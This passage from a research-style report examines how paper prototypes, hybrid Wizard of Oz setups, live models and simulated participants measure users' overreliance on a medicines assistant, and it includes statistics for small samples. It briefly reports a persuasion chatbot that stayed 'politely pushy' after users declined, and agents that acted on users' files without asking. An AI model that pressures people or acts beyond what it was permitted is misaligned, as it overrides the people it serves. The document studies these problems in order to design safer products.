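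Based on the mazes and another virtual test, in which the robot got lost on the way to a meeting, the researchers expected people to ignore a robot that had already failed. But of the 29 people whose robot had failed, 27 followed it or stood beside it, as did all 13 people whose robot had worked properly.

A system that a person controlled by hand thus revealed overtrust that the virtual tests had missed, which is a good reason to take staged tests seriously. But there is also reason to distrust the rates they produce, because about half of the people turned away from the robot after it failed in one setting, and almost nobody did after much the same failure in the other.

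Wagner et al. offer several explanations. Some participants assumed the smoke was part of the experiment, and many never noticed the exit sign, so they may not have realised they had a choice. The Georgia Tech Research Institute suggests that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Robinette and colleagues admit they can't tell which setting is closer to a real emergency.

Sessions could likewise overstate or understate how often people accept wrong answers from the medicines assistant. With nothing at stake, a participant may accept a card that she would have checked at home. But someone in pain late at night may be less willing to look for a leaflet than a comfortable participant who has one beside her. The team can explore the effect of time pressure by giving participants 30 seconds for half of the cards, chosen at random, and no limit for the rest. If participants check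 less and accept more wrong cards under the limit, the untimed acceptance rate probably understates how often hurried users would accept wrong answers.

The building experiment also shows a problem with asking about trust afterwards. When the researchers asked participants whether they had trusted the robot, 81 percent indicated that following it meant they had. Wagner et al. interpret this as people inferring their trust from what they had just done. A trust rating given right after a decision slip may therefore only repeat the decision.

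### Habits that take weeks to form

If the finished assistant gets 1 answer in 100 wrong, someone who asks it two questions a day will go about seven weeks, on average, before getting a wrong answer. By then she may have stopped opening leaflets to check the answers. This kind of complacency cannot develop in an hour-long session, where a participant sees only a handful of correct answers and knows somebody is watching.

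Some evidence suggests that passive acceptance develops with use. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged news stories with the help of a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers classified 14 participants, or 21 percent, as having moved from active effort to passive acceptance. One of them said at the start that the chatbot had supplied useful ideas and that they were improving, but four weeks later felt "fairly passive" because the chatbot had done the fact-checking. However, the group is small, and the classification relies on participants' descriptions of themselves.

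Anthropic has looked at how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's text, includes the caveat that new users have to approve every action by default. Part of the change may therefore come from people adjusting the settings to their taste. The increase in interruptions also suggests that some users replace approving each step with interrupting the agent.

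Jones and colleagues found little sign that people need weeks to start relying on an AI adviser. When participants disagreed with GPT-5 on the first question, they switched to its answer 83 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that trust starts high and falls when people see evidence of mistakes. If that is right, a single session can capture much of people's initial willingness to accept answers. Longer use may mainly change how often they check.

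Checking therefore matters even when a participant makes no mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that someone who relies heavily on a system and rarely verifies it may be overreliant even if the usual measures look fine. The team can compare how many source cards each participant turns over in the first four tasks and the last four. If checking drops within an hour, it will probably drop further at home, but if it stays level, the team still doesn't know what will happen in the seventh week.

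### Approving what an agent will do

When an assistant carries out tasks, people can accept a mistake before it happens by approving a flawed plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and an agent that ran on GPT-3.5. Participants worked on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could only watch.

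Three of the six plans had a flaw. Among participants who could not edit the plans, only 3 to 21 percent, depending on the task and group, said they did not trust the flawed plan to produce a correct outcome. He et al. suggest that the plans misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required.

That conclusion is sound for the currency task and less certain for the other two. The flawed credit card plan still led to the right result in 78 percent of the fully automatic runs, so people who trusted it were usually right about the outcome. The flawed plan for booking a television repair succeeded in 44 percent. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy euros and also sell dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one. At most 20 percent of the people who couldn't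 edit this plan distrusted it. They had learned the one-action rule in a tutorial, but such a rule is easy to forget.

Letting people intervene helped only a little. When people could edit the currency plan, the success rate rose from zero to between 10 and 13 percent, but editing also made the good plans slightly worse. In a travel task, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, even though the plan was good. The result was correct in 3 to 6 percent of cases when the agent ran by itself and in 22 to 23 percent when people reviewed every action.

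A team can stage the approval of a plan on paper. The facilitator hands over a card such as this one:

1. Order a refill of warfarin.
2. Order ibuprofen for back pain.
3. Set a daily reminder to take both at 8 a.m.

The participant can sign the card showing the plan, cross out a step or refuse. In the real product, the plan is also a short text that the user reads before anything happens, so the card comes fairly close to it. The card should state which steps the user can undo. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners cared about whether actions could be undone when deciding what to permit.

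Execution is much harder to stage because it depends on how a model turns each step into an action. He et al. found that 235 of 717 runs went wrong even though the plan was good, mostly because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a usable action. They used GPT-3.5, and current agents are far more capable, but a person playing the agent would hide such failures whatever the model. Anyone who read "buy euros and sell dollars" would carry out both transactions, so the mistake in the currency task would never happen in a paper prototype.

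An hour is also too short for people to get tired of approving things. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. User review was a factor in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. Some people would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The team can't recreate that with 12 cards, but it can place an "Always allow" card next to "Allow once" and record when a participant first reaches for it.

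### What eight participants can and can't rule out

Chance alone limits what a small session can show. Suppose none of eight participants accepts a wrong card. If a share *p* of users would do so under the same conditions, the probability of getting eight who don't is (1 − *p*)⁸. The team can look for the largest *p* at which this result would still happen 5 percent of the time:

1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 0.31

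Up to 31 percent of users could therefore overrely, and a session with no overreliance at all would still not be surprising enough to rule that out. This is a one-sided 95 percent bound. A similar calculation gives the chance that a problem affecting 5 percent of users shows up at least once:

1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34

About two times in three, the team would miss it.

| Participants | Highest share of users compatible with no overreliance | Chance of seeing a problem that affects 5% of users |
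|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 23% |
| 8 | 31% | 34% |
| 20 | 14% | 64% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |

Positive results are just as imprecise. If four of eight participants overrely, the true share of users who would do so could reasonably be anywhere from 16 to 84 percent. If only one does, the team knows that overreliance can happen, but the true share might be below 1 percent. All these figures assume that the participants are a random sample of future users, so they don't apply to a test on eight colleagues from the next office.

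The formula for the bound requires independent decisions, so it should count participants even when each one makes several decisions. Eight participants with three wrong cards each make 24 decisions, and if they rejected the wrong card every time, counting decisions would lower the bound from 31 to 12 percent. But one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. A participant who distrusts all chatbots will probably reject all three wrong cards, and the second and third rejections add little information. Her decisions can also influence each other, for example if one suspicious card makes her check the next.

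A standard correction estimates how many independent decisions the data are worth:

Effective number = decisions ÷ (1 + (decisions per person − 1) × similarity)

Similarity runs from 0, when a person's decisions are unrelated, to 1, when they are always the same. At 0.5, the 24 decisions count as 24 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 12, and the bound is 22 percent. At 1, they count as only 8, and the bound returns to 31 percent. With so few people, the team can't estimate the similarity well, so the cautious choice is to count each person once. Jones and colleagues based most of their main tests on a single decision per participant, about the fifth question.

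The team should therefore report how many people accepted none, one, two or all three of their wrong cards. Eleven acceptances in 24 decisions could come from four people who accept nearly everything or from all eight accepting one or two each. In the first case, some users may need much more help than others, while in the second, the wording of particular cards may be the cause. Three cards per person is also a small sample, and people might have accepted a different three mistakes more or less often.

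### Biases in the measured rate

Testing more participants would reduce chance error, but it would not correct for bias from the conditions of the session. The table compares the session with ordinary use of the finished product. Biases in opposite directions may partly cancel out, but the evidence doesn't show how large most of them are.

| Source of bias | Effect on measured overreliance | How well established |
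|---|---|---|
| Revealing right answers when users would not learn them | Lowers it if the assistant has made mistakes | Well: Jones and colleagues found it in a randomised experiment, though only over five questions. |
| Withholding right answers that users would soon learn | Raises it | Well, from the same experiment. |
| Questions on which participants have no firm opinion | Raises it | Well: initial confidence predicted resistance in all four of their experiments. |
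| Short, fixed answers instead of conversation | Lowers it | Fairly well: one large experiment, but with hints that gave no reasons. |
| A person composing the answers | Lowers it | Fairly well: one large experiment in which the advisers were trying to persuade. |
| A visible person handing them over | Probably lowers it | Weakly: the wilderness experiment supports it, but small robot studies found little or no effect. |
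| Asking for a first answer | Lowers it | Moderately: two experiments agree, but the effects were small or hard to separate from other changes. |
| Far more mistakes than the product would make | Probably lowers it | Mixed: the effect may be small when nobody confirms the mistakes. |
| Mistakes that people invented | Either | It is well established that some kinds of mistake are easier to spot, but the net effect depends on the deck. |
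| Nothing at stake | Either | Unsettled: the virtual and real robot tests gave opposite results. |
| No time pressure | Probably lowers it | Weakly: it is one of several explanations for the evacuation result. |
| No time for habit or fatigue to develop | Probably lowers it | Moderately for reduced checking, weakly for accepting more wrong answers. |
| An observer and a leaflet within reach | Probably lowers it | Plausible, but without a direct test. |
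| The wish to please the team | Probably raises it | Plausible, but hard to separate from trust in the assistant. |

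## Checking the findings against a working model

Much of the bias in a paper session comes from having a person answer instead of a model, so the obvious remedy is to use a model. Connecting a mock-up of the medicines assistant to a commercial language model now probably takes no longer than writing a good deck of cards. If so, a team could reasonably ask why it should use the cards at all.

### The case for starting with a live model

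Pang, Schroeder and colleagues (2025) raise this question in *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI*. They reviewed 153 papers on language models published from 2020 to 2024 at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. In 96 of the papers, a language model ran at least part of a system or prototype. About 61 percent of the 153 papers presented a new system or tool, compared with about 25 percent of CHI papers overall. Pang and colleagues think this may be because language models have made good prototypes easier to build.

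Pang and colleagues point out that Wizard of Oz studies became popular as a quick and cheap way to try out future technology. A live model may now be just as quick and cheap, and even the best operator can't perfectly imitate a machine. Other researchers may therefore start to expect studies to use a live model, whose results should be closer to real use. Pang and colleagues leave the question for the field to settle. Their argument is especially strong for overtrust, which depends on how the assistant errs.

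Checking findings against a working model is most useful to a team that has already chosen a commercial model and can test it today. For other teams, the product's model may not exist yet. A prototype that runs on a current commercial model shows how people react to that model with that set of instructions, and the finished assistant may behave differently. Of the 153 papers in the review, 130 used or studied OpenAI's GPT models, which the company can change at any time. One research team in the review also found that small changes to a prompt, meant to improve one thing, often made others drastically worse.

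Staged answers let the team decide exactly where mistakes appear and correct them afterwards. At a realistic error rate, most sessions with a live model will contain no mistakes. When a mistake does occur, the facilitator may not notice it, and the participant may leave believing it. The team could instruct the model to give planted wrong answers, but then people would again be choosing the mistakes. Srinivasan and Thomason used a simulated assistant in most of their experiments to control both its accuracy and its stated confidence.

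Paper also lets a team try features that nobody has built. Suppose the medicines assistant is meant to detect from pharmacy records that a participant has run out of warfarin and order more. A live prototype would need access to the records and the ordering system, while a card takes five minutes to write. Cheaper models wouldn't make the prototype much easier to build, because the team would still need access and permission.

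None of these replies helps a team that wants to know how often users will accept the finished assistant's mistakes. The team will eventually need the real model to find out, but it can take several useful steps before then.

### An operator who checks the model's drafts

In a hybrid Wizard of Oz study, a model writes the answers and an operator decides what to do with them. Gmeiner, Holstein and Martelaro (2025), in *Prototyping Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz*, used this method to develop SocraBot, an assistant for mechanical designers. SocraBot ran on GPT-4o and followed what designers said and did on screen as they designed an engine bracket. One researcher chose when the model should draft a question or tip and whether to send it.

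With the first five designers, the model often misjudged which stage of the work they had reached, so its messages were irrelevant. The operator recorded why each message was withheld. The researchers then split the job into two steps. The model identified the stage, which the operator could correct, and then wrote a message for that stage. With the next five designers, the operator overrode about half of the model's stage choices. These designers' finished brackets scored 4.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.6 in the first round and 1.0 for five people who had worked without SocraBot.

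The 4.4 is for the model and the operator working together, and the model alone would probably have done worse. In a test of overtrust, if the operator stops every bad draft, participants see an assistant that is more reliable than the product and get no wrong answers to accept, so the test can't measure overtrust.

The operator of a medicines assistant should therefore pass on every draft unless it could put the participant in danger. For three questions chosen in advance, the operator replaces the draft with a wrong answer from the error repository and adds the wrong answer to the conversation record the model receives. The model must then answer any follow-up question as if it had given the wrong answer itself. It is useful to know whether it defends the mistake or corrects it.

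This restores the model's wording, its length and its response to a participant's doubts, while the team still decides where the main mistakes fall. Delays must again be equal, because somebody has to read each draft. Gmeiner and colleagues note that the operator's judgement influences the results, that other researchers would find the conditions hard to repeat, and that the method doesn't scale to many participants. The team should save each draft alongside what the participant saw, so that readers can see how much the tested assistant differed from the model, for example if the operator changed 20 of 96 answers.

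### Filling the mock-up with a model's answers

A team can also collect a model's answers before the session. Subramonyam, Seifert and Adar first described a tool for this in *ProtoAI* in 2021, when most design software still treated AI as a black box. In their imagined example, a designer is designing face unlock for a phone. She uploads photographs taken in different conditions, runs the company's model on all of them, and sees a mock-up of the phone's screen for each result. The model rejects the owner in 16 percent of the photographs, and she notices that it fails when people are far away or have their eyes closed. She adds a message asking the user to move closer.

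The medicines team can do much the same by copying a comparable model's replies onto its cards, though the cards still can't respond to the participant. ProtoAI showed its previews to the designer, so it gave no evidence of how users would react.

Recordings of finished paper sessions are useful here too. Before the live sessions, Gmeiner and colleagues had compared SocraBot's messages with human ones in a table. SocraBot's messages looked sensible, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the messages would have helped, because the table left out what the designer had already tried. They then built a tool that replayed recordings from 15 earlier sessions and let the researchers ask the model for a message at any moment.

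For a paper test, the team can pause the recording just before each card appears and give a comparable model everything the participant had asked up to that point. The model might respond with a question about how much ibuprofen the participant takes, where the card read "Yes". Eight participants with 12 questions each give 96 comparisons. These show how realistic the cards were, but not how the participants would have reacted to the model's responses.

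### A model in the role of the future assistant

A general model can also stand in for an assistant that doesn't exist yet. Fang and colleagues used GPT-4 this way to learn how people respond to a chatbot that encourages environmentally friendly choices, without turning GPT-4 into the product.

The researchers first ran 131 conversations without human participants, each 25 messages long, with GPT-4 playing both the assistant and the person talking to it. They varied the assistant's instructions, whether it admitted to being a bot, and its temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's wording is. Automatic measures detected almost no hostility in the assistant's messages, but the assistant became repetitive. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the similarity between its successive messages rose from 0.53 early in the conversation to 0.66 near the end. Its messages also became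 harder to read, especially at the highest temperature.

The researchers then chose the settings that had worked best and recruited 56 people to chat with "Jamie" about electric cars. Participants rated the conversation's quality 4.42 out of 5, although many realised Jamie was a bot because it typed so fast. In matched sets of 25 conversations, the assistant repeated itself less with people than with the simulated participant (0.48 against 0.57), and its messages stayed about equally readable throughout.

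Two experts who read these 50 conversations found problems that the automatic measures had missed. The assistant was "politely pushy" with people even after they had made clear that they didn't want an electric car. It also assumed that they could charge a car at home or had no money worries. One failure occurred only in conversations between the models, when they swapped roles and the assistant began to explain that it couldn't afford a car.

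The rehearsal between models therefore made repetition look worse than it was with people, and did little to reveal the pushiness and false assumptions. False assumptions would matter a great deal in a medicines assistant. If it wrongly assumes that a participant uses no other medicines, its advice can be correct for most people but dangerous for her. A rehearsal is still worth running because it can expose abusive or nonsensical replies before any participant has to read them.

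GPT-4 is now outdated, and Fang and colleagues did not measure whether people accepted wrong answers. Using a model in this role lets participants have a real conversation again, but researchers lose control over the mistakes, which may also differ from those the finished assistant makes.

### Replacing the participants

A team that uses a model to play the participant in rehearsals may be tempted, when short of time, to also let models decide whether to accept the wrong cards. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested this idea against results from people.

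They used an earlier study called Rel-A.I., in which 50 people saw a question and only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's". Each person then chose whether to use the completed answer or look it up. The questions came from five subjects, and the openings sounded confident, fairly confident or unsure. Wang and Hu gave the same 90 questions to several openly available models and compared the models' choices with the published human averages. Averaged across the five subjects, the share of decisions to rely on the AI came out as follows:

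| Who decided | Confident opening | Fairly confident | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 54% | 9% |
| Mistral Small | 43% | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen 72B | 35% | 22% | 0.3% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 93% | 93% | 77% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for Phi 3.5 mini and Qwen 0.5B are shares of actual choices, while those for the other two models are the average probability the model gave to relying. Mistral Small came closest to people overall, but its rates differed from theirs by an average of 22.5 percentage points across the 15 combinations of subject and opening. Like people, it relied more on confident answers than on unsure ones, but the gap was 32 points, compared with 77 for people. A team that used it to test the effect of a confident tone would get the direction right but badly underestimate the size.

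Mistral Small could not accurately estimate smaller differences, such as people's slightly greater reliance on the AI in mathematics than in law. Its estimates of such differences between subject areas were off by 8.3 points on average. Assuming that the subject area made no difference would have given an error of 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with another 50 people would give an error of about 3.5.

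Giving the models different personalities did not solve the problem. Phi 3.5 mini's average error in the rates fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but its error in the differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2. With the larger models, even swapping which of two letters meant "rely" could move a rate by more than 20 points.

Wang and Hu had only average results for the human participants, and they did not test the leading commercial models, which might do better. A more capable model could also be a worse stand-in for users for some purposes. It would probably identify ibuprofen as unsafe with warfarin and reject a card that many people accept. To find out whether simulated users behave like its own, a team has to test people on the same task, which already gives it the human results.

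Simulated participants may also follow the designer's intention more closely than real users would. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) looked at tests of where people click first on a page. Models tend to pick the label whose wording resembles the task, so they can predict the designer's intention better than users' actual clicks. A simulated participant in the medicines test might therefore open the source link because its label mentions checking.

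Simulated participants are more useful for testing a study's questions. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) creates groups of 50 simulated people with different backgrounds, and researchers read the reasons these people give for their answers to see whether everyone understood a question the same way. The medicines team could check its task sheets and sorting cards this way before the first session. If several simulated participants take "would check" to mean checking the medicine packet, the wording needs revising.

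### The missing direct comparison

No published study seems to have tested the same assistant both as a staged prototype and with a live model, and compared how often people accepted its wrong answers. Each of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* apparently used either an actual AI system or a simulated one, but not both.

Srinivasan and Thomason came closest to checking simulated findings against a working model. When a user's trust was low, their simulated assistant gave reasons for its answer, which reduced underreliance. When trust was high, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong, which reduced overreliance. They then repeated the test on the same science questions with a live model, a small version of Llama 3.1, and 30 people in each group.

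| | Ordinary live assistant | Live assistant that adapts to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Underreliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |

An improvement first found with a simulated assistant therefore also appeared with a live one. This is encouraging for teams that use staged answers to choose between two designs. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the simulated or the live assistant, and they could not control how often the live one was wrong. So the experiments can't show whether a staged test accurately measures the level of overreliance.

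Jones and colleagues' experiment comparing GPT-5 with human advisers bears on the same question, but its two groups may have differed in ways that chance alone wouldn't produce. Of the 141 people first placed with GPT-5, 66 had been waiting for a human partner and were moved when none turned up within three minutes.

*Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) compared a scripted robot with one controlled by a language model. Usability ratings did not differ significantly, but perceived confidence was higher with the model (5.6 versus 4.4). Participants sometimes criticised the model's inappropriate answers and long delays. The researchers did not measure overreliance, so the higher confidence could have been good or bad.

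### How to run the comparison

A research group could fill this gap by testing three versions of the medicines assistant. One group of participants would get cards with mistakes that people wrote, another would get cards with a model's own wrong answers, and a third would use the live model. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the content of the mistakes matters, and comparing the last two would show the effect of real conversation.

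The hardest part is getting the live model to be wrong on the same questions as the cards. If the model gets one answer in 100 wrong, the researchers need about 1,200 questions to find 12 wrong answers. A program can submit the questions quickly, but a pharmacist will need 20 hours to check the replies at one minute each. The researchers then ask each of the 12 questions another 20 times and keep only those that the model nearly always gets wrong. These questions will be unusually difficult for the model, so the researchers can compare the methods but can't estimate how often users of the product would be misled.

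The procedure should otherwise be as similar as possible for everyone:

1. The researchers assign each participant to a version at random and describe the assistant to all of them in the same words.
2. Every participant deals with the same questions about an invented patient. The first message has fixed wording, because someone who phrases a question carefully might otherwise get a better answer from the live model.
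3. All answers appear on the same kind of screen after the same delay, and participants can ask follow-up questions. In the card versions, a hidden operator sends prepared replies.
4. Everyone records a final decision, and the researchers also count source checks and collect trust ratings.
5. A pharmacist reads each live conversation before the participant leaves and corrects anything wrong in it.

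The number of participants depends on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose overreliance is 30 percent with cards and 45 percent with the live model, and each person makes one decision about a wrong answer. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided 5 percent test, the number in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.375 × 0.625) + 0.84 × √(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55)]² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 163

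Here 0.375 is the average of the two rates. Each group needs 163 people, so two groups need 326 and all three need 489, before any allowance for testing more than one difference. Detecting a gap of only 10 points, between 30 and 40 percent, would take 356 people per group. If the live model gives the expected wrong answer only 80 percent of the time, its group needs 204 people instead of 163.

Asking each person about three wrong answers instead of one would somewhat reduce the number of people needed. 109 people per group would be enough if the similarity between one person's decisions were 0.5.

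Even with 163 people per group, a study could not prove that the two methods agree. If both groups overrelied about 30 percent of the time, the true difference could still be as much as 10 percentage points in either direction. With eight people per group, a team could detect only a very large difference. If one person accepted the wrong answer on the card, at least six would have to accept the live model's wrong answer for the difference to be statistically significant.

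### Choosing a method

Most product teams can't recruit hundreds of people, and many of their questions don't require it. The table lists the methods roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| The team's question | Cheapest method that can answer it | Result that should send the team on |
|---|---|---|
| Are the instructions and questions clear? | Simulated participants or a few colleagues | They understand the wording as the team meant it, so it is ready for real participants. |
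| What do people expect the assistant to do? | A welcome screen, blank cards and a sorting task | People would trust it, without checking, on something that could hurt them. |
| Can a wrong answer get past users of this design? | A paper deck with about eight people | Nobody accepts one, which may only mean that the team's mistakes were too easy to spot. If somebody does, the team changes the design and tests again first. |
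| Does a real model make mistakes that the deck left out? | The questions from the sessions, put to a comparable model several times each | It fails in new ways, or its answers depend heavily on what the user says next. The team adds any new mistakes to the deck. |
| How do people react when they can argue or ask for more? | A model's drafts, with an operator who intervenes only for safety or to insert a planned mistake | The operator has to change many other drafts, so participants are no longer seeing what the model would do. |
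| Which of two designs leads to less overreliance? | Staged answers, with enough people randomly assigned to each design | One design is clearly safer, and the team needs to know whether that holds with a live model. |
| How often do users accept the finished assistant's mistakes? | The product's own model, with realistic tasks and a large sample, followed by checks in ordinary use | The model or the design changes, so the old rate may no longer apply. |
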